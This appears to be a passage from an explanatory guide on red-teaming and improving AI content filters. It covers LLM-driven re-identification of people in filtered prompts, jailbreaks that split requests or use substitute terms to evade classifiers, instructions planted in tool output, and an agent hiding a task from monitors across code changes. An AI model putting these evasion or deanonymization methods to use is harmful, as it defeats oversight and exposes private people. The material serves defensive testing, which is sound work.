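A real intruder would usually have to search a much larger group than the charity's list of 200. Suppose the details left in a prompt fit one person in 500. There is about a two-thirds chance that nobody else on the list fits, so the tester will usually pick the right client. In a town of 50,000, about 100 people would fit. The charity can add invented decoys who share villages and occupations with the clients, then see how quickly correct matches fall as the list grows.

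The share of people who can be identified may fall slowly as the number of candidate accounts grows. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. With the confidence threshold set so that nine in ten proposed matches were right, the models found 68% of the people among 1,000 candidate accounts and about 55% among 89,000.

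Profiles that are too distinctive inflate the result in the same way. People who invent profiles tend to include unusual details, such as a job as a lighthouse keeper or a lottery win, and a list full of these would make any filter look bad. Drawing occupations and family sizes from published statistics reduces this problem.

Another unrealistic feature is that everyone in the prompts is on the list. An outsider often can't be sure of that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision, here with simpler symbols:

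precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of people sought who are on the list. Of the people on the list, T is the share the tester matches correctly, and F is the share the tester matches to someone else. N is the share of people not on the list whom the tester matches to someone anyway. In the charity's test, π is 1, T is 0.44 and F is 0.11, so precision is 80%. If only one person in ten were on the list and N were 0.15, precision would fall to 23%, even though the tester would still correctly match 44% of the people on the list.

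Krčo and colleagues measure re-identification risk without a candidate list. In their benchmark, a language model guesses each person's details from the anonymised text. If the model recovers a direct identifier, they count the person as re-identified. Otherwise, they estimate the risk statistically from the indirect identifiers it guessed correctly.

The test can also make identification too hard. If the list leaves out the brother's ferry accident, the tester can't use that fact to identify the person, although anyone in the village could.

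### The motivated intruder

The ICO requires organisations to consider what a "motivated intruder" could do with data they believe is anonymous. A motivated intruder is someone who wants to identify a person in the data, is reasonably competent and has access to the internet, libraries and public documents. The intruder may also question people who know more, or advertise for such people. The ICO's list of likely sources includes the electoral roll, local newspapers, social media and AI chatbots. The ICO doesn't normally assume that the intruder has specialist skills or will commit a crime, but it tells organisations to consider more capable intruders when the data is valuable.

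Intruders can be journalists, stalkers, estranged partners or researchers who want to show that a dataset is unsafe. Their prior knowledge matters as much as their skill. For the charity, the most worrying intruder may be a client's former partner, who would recognise the bus route at once without searching online.

A claimed match needs checking. The ICO does not treat an educated guess as a disclosure, even if it turns out to be right, because there must be some certainty that the information concerns a particular person. The charity checks claims about invented clients against its answer key, but someone who holds the original records has to check claims about real people.

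Two earlier tests by or for the UK's Office for National Statistics show how much the intruder's resources and knowledge matter. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers looking for 50 people in a labour survey correctly matched six using open sources, and 12 after buying commercial data. In a test on census results, staff made 81 claims, 59 of them about family and friends, and 40 of the 81 were right.

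Filtered prompts may still fall under data protection law even if they pass such a test. If the model provider is a processor, meaning it handles the prompts only on the charity's behalf, the ICO looks at whether the data is personal in the charity's hands. It is, because the charity still has the original note. Masking then counts as a security measure, not anonymisation. The ICO is reviewing this guidance after a 2025 change in UK law.

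### A search dataset and 98,501 targets

d'Entremont and colleagues ran a much larger intruder test of their own. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share search data with rival search engines. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Alphabet must anonymise it. Alphabet has to remove account and device identifiers and the time of day, and give locations only by region. It must drop any query containing a name or other term that too few signed-in users have searched for. It may keep at most three related queries together under a random number.

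Six testers worked for three weeks in October and November 2026 on six months of searches from six countries. They compiled profiles of real people from public sources such as conference programmes, then looked for searches those people might have made. Alphabet compared the proposed matches with the names on the accounts and gave the testers only totals.

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Targeted | 98,501 |
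| Testers proposed a match | 1,972 |
| At least one group of queries correctly matched | 93 |
| Match wrong | 1,118 |
| Unclear, for example because the user had not signed in | 761 |

The verified rate is 93 out of 98,501, or 0.094%, below the 0.47% limit the researchers had set in advance for acceptable risk. If every unclear match were correct, the rate would be 0.867%, above the limit, but that is unlikely. If the unclear matches were correct as often as the settled ones, the rate would be about 0.15%.

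The cost of trying explains little of the low rate. Each verified match took an average of three hours of work, worth about €105, which d'Entremont and colleagues conclude would not deter an intruder. Uncertainty protects people better here, because an intruder without Alphabet's records couldn't tell the 93 correct matches from more than a thousand wrong ones.

The result covers a narrow kind of attack. The ethics board barred the testers from looking for friends and family, who accounted for most of the claims in the census test. The testers also tried starting from a search and working towards a name, but produced only two suspected matches, which Alphabet never checked. The Commission's measures aim to protect the person who typed a query, not other people mentioned in it. Those other people matter more for a guardrail, since the caseworker's note is about somebody else.

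Alphabet funded the study, provided the computing environment and verified the matches. The researchers report that the company had no part in the design or analysis. Alphabet had earlier reported identifying several people in under two hours from data prepared under the Commission's draft measures, so it is not clear that a finding of low risk suited the company.

### How a risk model leads to a recall of 0.976

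The intruder test left out names that Alphabet's detector had failed to remove. d'Entremont and colleagues instead calculated how good the detector would need to be. Their model assumes a 30% chance that a recipient deliberately attacks the data and a 12.6% chance of a data breach. If an attack would identify a share V of people, the overall risk is:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V)

The strictest risk limit they found in standards for data that is not released publicly is 5%. Setting the risk to 0.05 gives a V of about 0.119. The model treats anyone whose direct identifier the detector misses as identified, so V is also the detector's miss rate, and the required recall is about 0.881. If we don't count contracts and security as lowering the risk, the miss rate can't exceed 5%, and the required recall is 0.95.

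The 0.976 comes from a further adjustment. The researchers assume a 90% chance that the information used for a match contains no errors, and a 23% chance that anyone can verify a suspected match. They multiply the 5% limit by both, which gives about 1%. V then falls to 0.0235, so one minus V is 0.976. Dividing 0.0235 among five teams of attackers gives roughly the 0.47% limit for the intruder test.

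The adjustment makes sense for the intruder test, which counts only verified matches and so understates how many people an attack could identify. It is harder to justify for a detector. Errors and failed checks make a leaked name less useful to an intruder, and that alone would be a reason to accept lower recall from the detector.

The calculation also assumes one direct identifier per query. If a prompt contained two and the misses were independent, the detector would need a recall of about 0.988 for each. The calculation sets no requirement for indirect identifiers. An operator can reuse the method with its own estimates of attack and breach, but a recall of 0.976 is not a general standard. The study did not measure whether Alphabet's detector reaches that recall, and *Anonymous in Name Only* had already found hundreds of full names in data filtered under the Commission's measures.

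### Language models as intruders

In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from people's online writing, even when the writer doesn't state them. A 2025 successor called AutoProfiler extracted such attributes with 85% to 92% accuracy, according to Lermen and colleagues, but its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to see whether the attributes identified a person.

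Work from 2026 automates that last step. In the table, "identified" means the share of all the people sought whom the models matched correctly.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Identified | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues: LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | About 89,000 | 45% | 1% of matches |
| Lermen and colleagues: earlier and later comments by the same Reddit user | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | 1% of matches |
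| Lermen and colleagues: film discussions in different Reddit forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 3% | 1% of matches |
| Lermen and colleagues: Hacker News users, with web search | 338 | Open web | 67% | 10% of matches |

An older statistical method identified 0.1% of the people in the LinkedIn test at the same error rate. The models relied mainly on what people wrote about rather than their style, so masking names would not stop them. They identified more people when they had more text to work with. When one match in ten was allowed to be wrong, they identified 3% of Reddit users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A filter that checks each prompt separately can't account for how details add up across prompts, although the provider may store months of them under one account.

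These rates are probably higher than an intruder would achieve against people who are trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues needed to know the right answers, so they either used people who had linked their own accounts or split one person's comments into two sets.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people who had described themselves on Reddit, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked models with web search to identify the subjects. The best model identified 48% of them. Without search, three models identified between 15% and 28% from what they had learned in training.

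The researchers then ran Presidio on 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. Average accuracy across 12 model set-ups fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one set-up still identified the subject in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio had little left to mask because the direct identifiers were already gone. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of time. The 85.3% figure is not an estimate for the general population, because the test included only interviews that a model had already identified, and everyone in them has a public web presence.

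Wrong answers were also common, but the models' stated confidence helped separate them from the right ones. Among the six strongest set-ups with search, between 18% and 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those given with high confidence. An intruder could therefore discard the doubtful names. In the Google search study, Gemini also gave confidence scores for its proposed matches, but the researchers had not calibrated them, so a high score did not guarantee a correct match. That may be one reason why the two studies give such different impressions. Another is that an interview contains eight rounds of talk about one person's work, while the search data contains at most three related queries at a time. A long case note pasted into a chatbot is closer to the interview.

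A charity that uses a language model to test its filter should count refusals separately, because a model can refuse to name someone even when the filter has left them identifiable. When Wen and Li told the models not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview named none of the 143 subjects, even though its searches had turned up the right person's name in 62% of cases.

### Consent, real users and deletion

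Invented people are the safest subjects, and they are sufficient for a test with a candidate list. But they can't be found on the web, so a test that includes web search needs real people who have agreed to it in writing. The agreement should cover which sources the testers may search, what happens if they find something sensitive, and when the charity will delete the results.

Nobody should try to identify the real users or clients in a log, because even a wrong match can do harm. In Wen and Li's tests, models sometimes chose another answer even though the right person was in their search results. In 82% of those cases, they named a specific innocent person. Lermen and colleagues did not try to identify truly anonymous Hacker News or Reddit users, but they did run their system on published interviews with real scientists. They judged that it had identified nine of 33, but could not fully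 verify this.

The table that links filtered prompts to consenting subjects is itself personal data. After scoring the test, the charity can delete that table and the testers' notes and search histories, and keep only the counts. Wen and Li do not release their interviews or the answers, and Lermen and colleagues withhold their code.

In the UK, if a contractor receives data described as anonymous and finds that it can identify people from it, the ICO also requires the contractor to treat the data as personal from then on and to tell the organisation that supplied it.

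## Choosing what to change once misses are found

An operator has to work out what caused each miss before changing anything, because a fix for one cause may do nothing for another. Suppose the bank's red-team exercise produced 60 misses. Staff find that 12 scored just below the filter's threshold, 18 concern subjects that the written policy doesn't mention, 20 use indirect wording, and 10 have harmless-looking prompts but answers that break the rules. Lowering the threshold would catch the first 12 and probably few of the other 48.

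| Pattern in the misses | Change | Main cost | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores just below the threshold | Lower the threshold | More false alarms | Recall and false positives on cases not used to set the threshold |
| Subjects missing from the policy | Widen the policy | Relabelling, more borderline cases | Plain requests on the new subjects, with permitted look-alikes |
| One style, language or format | Retrain on the misses | Labelling, new false alarms | New harmful and harmless prompts in that style |
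| Harm visible only in the answer | Judge the answer with its prompt | Computing, delay | Complete exchanges on the live configuration |
| Misses that another filter catches | Add that filter | Computing, more false alarms | A count of the misses both filters share |
| Many attempts, or one request in pieces | Monitor across requests | Storage, privacy, staff time | Scripted accounts and long conversations |
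| Details that identify people | Send less personal data | Less useful answers, or local hardware | A new re-identification test |

### Threshold, policy and training data

The scores of the misses show whether a lower threshold would help. If the threshold is 0.5 and a miss scored 0.45, lowering the threshold slightly will catch it. If the miss scored 0.02, the bank would have to flag nearly everything to catch it.

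Widening the policy changes which prompts count as misses, so the bank has to relabel its test set and score the old and new filters on the same labels. Otherwise recall could appear to fall just because the new policy covers harder subjects. If the guard accepts a written policy, updating that text may be enough, but a guard with fixed categories needs retraining.

Retraining on misses requires harmless examples in the same style. Without them, Karne's guard learned to flag indirect wording itself. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that learns from misses without retraining. The guardrail compares each prompt with a stored collection of jailbreaks and with summaries of papers about attacks. When its output check catches a jailbreak that its input check missed, it adds the prompt to the collection.

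The system started with nothing stored, and its input detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 adversarial prompts. It soon caught nearly all jailbreaks based on fixed templates, because new ones closely resemble old ones. It did much worse on two methods in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the prompt. The system learns only from misses that its output check catches, so the operator still needs to add misses that red-teamers find.

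Someone should check that prompts are labelled correctly before adding them to such a collection. The full system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. One was a request for a day's sightseeing in Rome, which matched an ordinary travel-planning prompt that had ended up in a public jailbreak dataset.

Changing a probe's design can be a better remedy than adding training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much as changing how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens, and the results were similar. If a probe averages those scores, thousands of harmless tokens can dilute a short harmful passage. Their MultiMax probe instead scores every token in several ways, takes the highest score from each and adds them up. This improved accuracy on long prompts, but they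 report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Judging the answer with its prompt

Catching the bank's last ten misses requires a check that covers the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar weakness in Anthropic's earlier design, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Some testers scattered a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and had the model reassemble it, so the input classifier never received the request whole. Others had the model answer in substitute terms, which an output classifier could not interpret without the prompt.

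Disguises like these often make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one such disguise and 32.3% under another. An attacker therefore gets worse answers, but the difference between the two disguises suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's capability.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier checks each batch of tokens in the context of the conversation and can stop the answer partway through. The researchers used their existing input classifier for this without special training. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now had to process the answers.

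A two-stage cascade reduced the compute needed. A classifier about a third the size of the main one checked all traffic and sent about 10% of it to the main one. This setup used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. An updated main classifier accounted for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe that uses activations from every layer of the protected model. The probe scores each token, and a running average smooths the scores so that one unusual token can't stop an answer. Each training label covers a whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges start harmlessly, so the researchers gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest. This let the probe score a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty.

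When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange. The system bases its decision on a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In the month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would produce 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports about 1% additional compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

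An operator that rents a model can't build the probe, but it can send each prompt and answer together to a guard model and use a filter that takes little compute as the first stage.

### How far the bounty results support the design

Testers attacked all four versions through bug bounties. A high-risk finding is a jailbreak that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The 95% ranges below follow from the counts, assuming attempts are independent.

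| System | Protected model | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per million (95% range) | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10–32) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1–32) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (3–21) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
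| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The rate fell from 18.7 to 5.1 findings per million attempts, but the last figure depends on a single finding. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, and a gap that large between them and the oldest system would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that judging prompt and answer together helps, but not for any ranking of the three newer systems. The true uncertainty is greater because attempts by the same person are not independent.

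The tests also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter more than the model behind them. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions with their grading rubrics, and shifted rewards towards jailbreaks that answered more questions. The old questions and rubrics probably made testers more effective, while the new rewards may have discouraged them from reporting partial successes.

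Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product. Expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade without the probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the final system after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Because experts found them in the previous version, this is weak evidence that none exists.

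Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 2025 system's 0.38%. Compared with the oldest system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses less than a twenty-fifth of the oldest system's computation.

### Two filters in series or in parallel

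In a two-stage cascade, overall recall is the product of the two stages' recall. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, overall recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. The 95% must be measured on exchanges the first stage escalated. If it was measured on all harmful exchanges, overall recall could be from 93% to 95%, depending on how many of the same cases both stages miss.

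Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds in their cascade. The probe passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model, so a harmful prompt with a low enough score still gets through. With about 8% of prompts sent on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The researchers also report that a cascade of this kind can do better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

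Filters can also run in parallel, with a flag from either one enough to block a prompt. Their miss rates multiply only if their errors are independent. Suppose filter A misses 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts and filter B misses 200. About 20 prompts would get past both filters if their errors were independent, but 100 would if filter B missed every prompt that filter A missed.

| Prompts missed by both | Recall of the pair |
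|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 20 (independent errors: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02) | 98% |
| 60 | 94% |
| 100 (B misses everything that A misses) | 90% |

In the last row, the second filter adds no recall. Real filters often share misses, as Karne found for most of the pairs he tested. Filters that work differently may share fewer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and their main classifier were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe and the main classifier also worked better than using either alone. They chose the weights on the same data they used for the final score, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

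Two filters run in parallel also produce the false alarms of both. If each flags 1% of harmless prompts, the pair flags between 1% and 2%. For a fair retest, the operator can raise the thresholds until the pair flags 1% of harmless prompts, then compare its recall with that of the better filter alone at the same rate.

### How much an output check recovers

Chang and colleagues measured how often an output check catches what an input check misses. They used only jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, an older and weakly protected model. The table shows their percentages as counts per 1,000 such jailbreaks.

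| | Caught at input | Missed at input | Recovered at output | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 863 | 137 | 22 | 115 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 592 | 408 | 56 | 352 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 438 | 562 | 17 | 545 |

GuardrailAgent's output check caught 15.9% of the input misses, which raised overall recall from 86.3% to 88.5%. Other counts in the paper suggest there were only about 70 of these misses and the output check caught about 11, so the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 26%.

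Output checks can do much better than this. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the successful prompts that got past the input classifier. GuardrailAgent's output check compares each answer with about 900 stored answers from earlier jailbreaks, so it may have trouble with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The bank should measure its own filters' recovery rate on prompts that its input guardrail has missed.

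GuardrailAgent's input check caught 93.1% of all the jailbreaks in the main test, but this result also depends partly on familiar attacks, since its stored papers describe several of the methods used in that test. It is slow as well, averaging 6.8 seconds for the input check and another 3.6 for the output check. Running both costs about $0.009 per prompt, or $9,000 per million prompts.

### Patterns across requests

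In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated search that defeated leading classifiers but triggered many flags along the way. Those flags are a reason to monitor across requests.

The simplest form of such monitoring counts flags per account. If a filter misses 5% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, as in the earlier example. If the operator suspends an account at its third flag, the attacker has only three attempts to get one through, and the chance falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³).

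Ordinary users would rarely reach three flags. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless prompts and a user sends 100, the chance of three or more false alarms is about 1 in 50,000. But false alarms cluster, so a security researcher might reach three in a morning, and a person should review each case before suspending an account. An attacker can also open more accounts. Seven of them would restore the chance of success to about 66%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get an account.

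Counting flags doesn't catch a harmful request split into pieces that never trigger one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on this problem. The benchmark has about 6,200 largely synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into between three and thirteen harmless-looking requests. In others, the harmful instruction is planted in a tool's output.

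Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on split requests and 0.99 on planted instructions. Those that judged the conversation's content had an AUC of only 0.52 on planted instructions, barely better than guessing. An operator whose model can send emails or run code should therefore monitor its actions as well as the conversation.

The researchers also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. They counted a flag as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the harmful goal. Flagging earlier would interrupt harmless work, and flagging later would be too late to prevent harm such as data theft. Every monitor did poorly on split requests by this standard. The researchers also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, or as many as 100,000 in a million harmless conversations.

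Giving a monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task across several code changes. Monitors that received more of the history missed the task, while one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. To retest this kind of monitor, the bank can script conversations that split a request over many turns, mix in harmless requests, and record when the monitor first flags the conversation.

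### What a proof of existence implies about cost

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, and the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true statements that a fixed set of mathematical rules cannot prove. It has three steps:

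1. Take the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one with harmless text, but only finitely many programs of length n or less. For any n, the statement is therefore true of some prompts.
2. Suppose that a checker could prove the statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt.
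3. The length of this search program grows only with the logarithm of n, so for a large enough n the program is shorter than n. It would then output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement.

The proof shows that a checker can't establish certain facts about how far a prompt can be compressed. But a guardrail can decide whether to block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt. The prompts in the proof come from the set that the policy already blocks, so the proof doesn't identify one that gets through. A guardrail that blocks everything is also finite, and nobody can evade it. The theorem doesn't account for false positives, so it can't exclude this case.

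Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy therefore needs a further argument. The conclusion may well be true of every guardrail that is useful in practice. Vassilev points out that human language is ambiguous enough to hide intent in countless ways, and testers have broken every system the UK AI Security Institute has examined. But that evidence comes from experience, and the theorem adds little to it.

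Even if such a prompt always exists, finding it could be cheap or prohibitively expensive. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, and the existence of a working prompt implies only that p is above zero. At ten cents an attempt, breaking a filter that misses one attempt in 20 would cost $2 on average, while breaking one that misses one in 200,000 would cost $20,000.

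Attackers can also share the cost of finding a jailbreak. If 1,000 people use one that cost $20,000 to find, the cost is $20 per person. The operator can limit how many people use it by finding and closing the gap quickly, so the time from first use to fix is worth measuring alongside recall.

NIST similarly recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. Some of the retesting can be automated. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* quotes Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, who wants every change to a model, prompt or agent to trigger a fixed set of attacks. This would catch old weaknesses that return, but finding new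 ones still requires an adaptive tester.

### Sending less personal data

When a filter misses personal data, the operator can change the filter or change what people send. The housing charity has four main options for the caseworker's note.

| Remedy | What happens to the note | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Placeholders replace the name, number, village, job and accident | The summary may omit why the client needs help | The filter misses a detail that nobody listed |
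| Generalising | "A driver in a rural area who recently lost a relative" | Someone has to decide how vague to be | The broader details still fit very few people |
| Local processing | The note stays whole on the charity's own computers | Hardware, maintenance and perhaps a weaker model | Staff, logs or backups expose it |
| Asking the user | The caseworker chooses what to remove before sending | Time on every prompt | Busy staff approve everything |

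Generalising keeps more of the meaning than masking but usually leaves fewer people who fit. In the earlier example, one person in a city of 500,000 was a vet with twins in a particular suburb. Masking the occupation leaves 2,000 candidates. If one person in 20 works in health care, replacing "vet" with "health worker" leaves 100. If half the population has children, also replacing "has twins" with "has children" raises the number to 2,500. These numbers are averages, and having more candidates offers little protection against a former partner who already knows the person's story.

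For both masking and generalising, the retest is another re-identification test with new testers. Caseworkers should also rate the resulting summaries without knowing which method produced them, because a filter that removes every useful detail would score very well if only privacy were measured.

Local processing is the only one of the four options that keeps the text from an outside provider even when the filter fails. The whole system has to be local, including the filter, because a hosted filter's provider would receive the original note. The charity can check where the text goes by putting a unique phrase in a note about an invented client, running the note through the system, and searching outgoing traffic, logs and backups for the phrase.

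Asking the user makes sense when the risk depends on local knowledge. A caseworker may know that the village has only one school bus, which a filter can't tell from the note. In the test by Shen and colleagues, people were also much better than GPT-4o at choosing which details a question required. But staff who see a warning on every prompt may stop reading it. To check for this, the charity could compare what caseworkers remove in the first week with what they remove three months later. It could also show the warning only for combinations of details that its re-identification test found risky.

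Before buying anything, the charity should consider whether the assistant needs the note at all. A form with fields for the housing problem, the deadline and the type of letter would cost little and keep the bus route and the ferry accident out of most prompts, so a filter wouldn't have to recognise them. When a letter needs the full story, as in an appeal based on a bereavement, local processing is safer.

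Collecting less data conflicts with monitoring across requests, which requires a record of what each account has sent. Chang and colleagues offer a mode without logs. When their system learns from users' prompts, it keeps only summaries or numerical representations, which they describe as non-identifying. But a summary of the caseworker's note could still mention the bus route and the accident. An operator can instead keep only the account, time, category and score of each flag, and delete these records after a set period. Those records are enough to spot someone who keeps trying, but not to recognise a harmful request split into harmless pieces.
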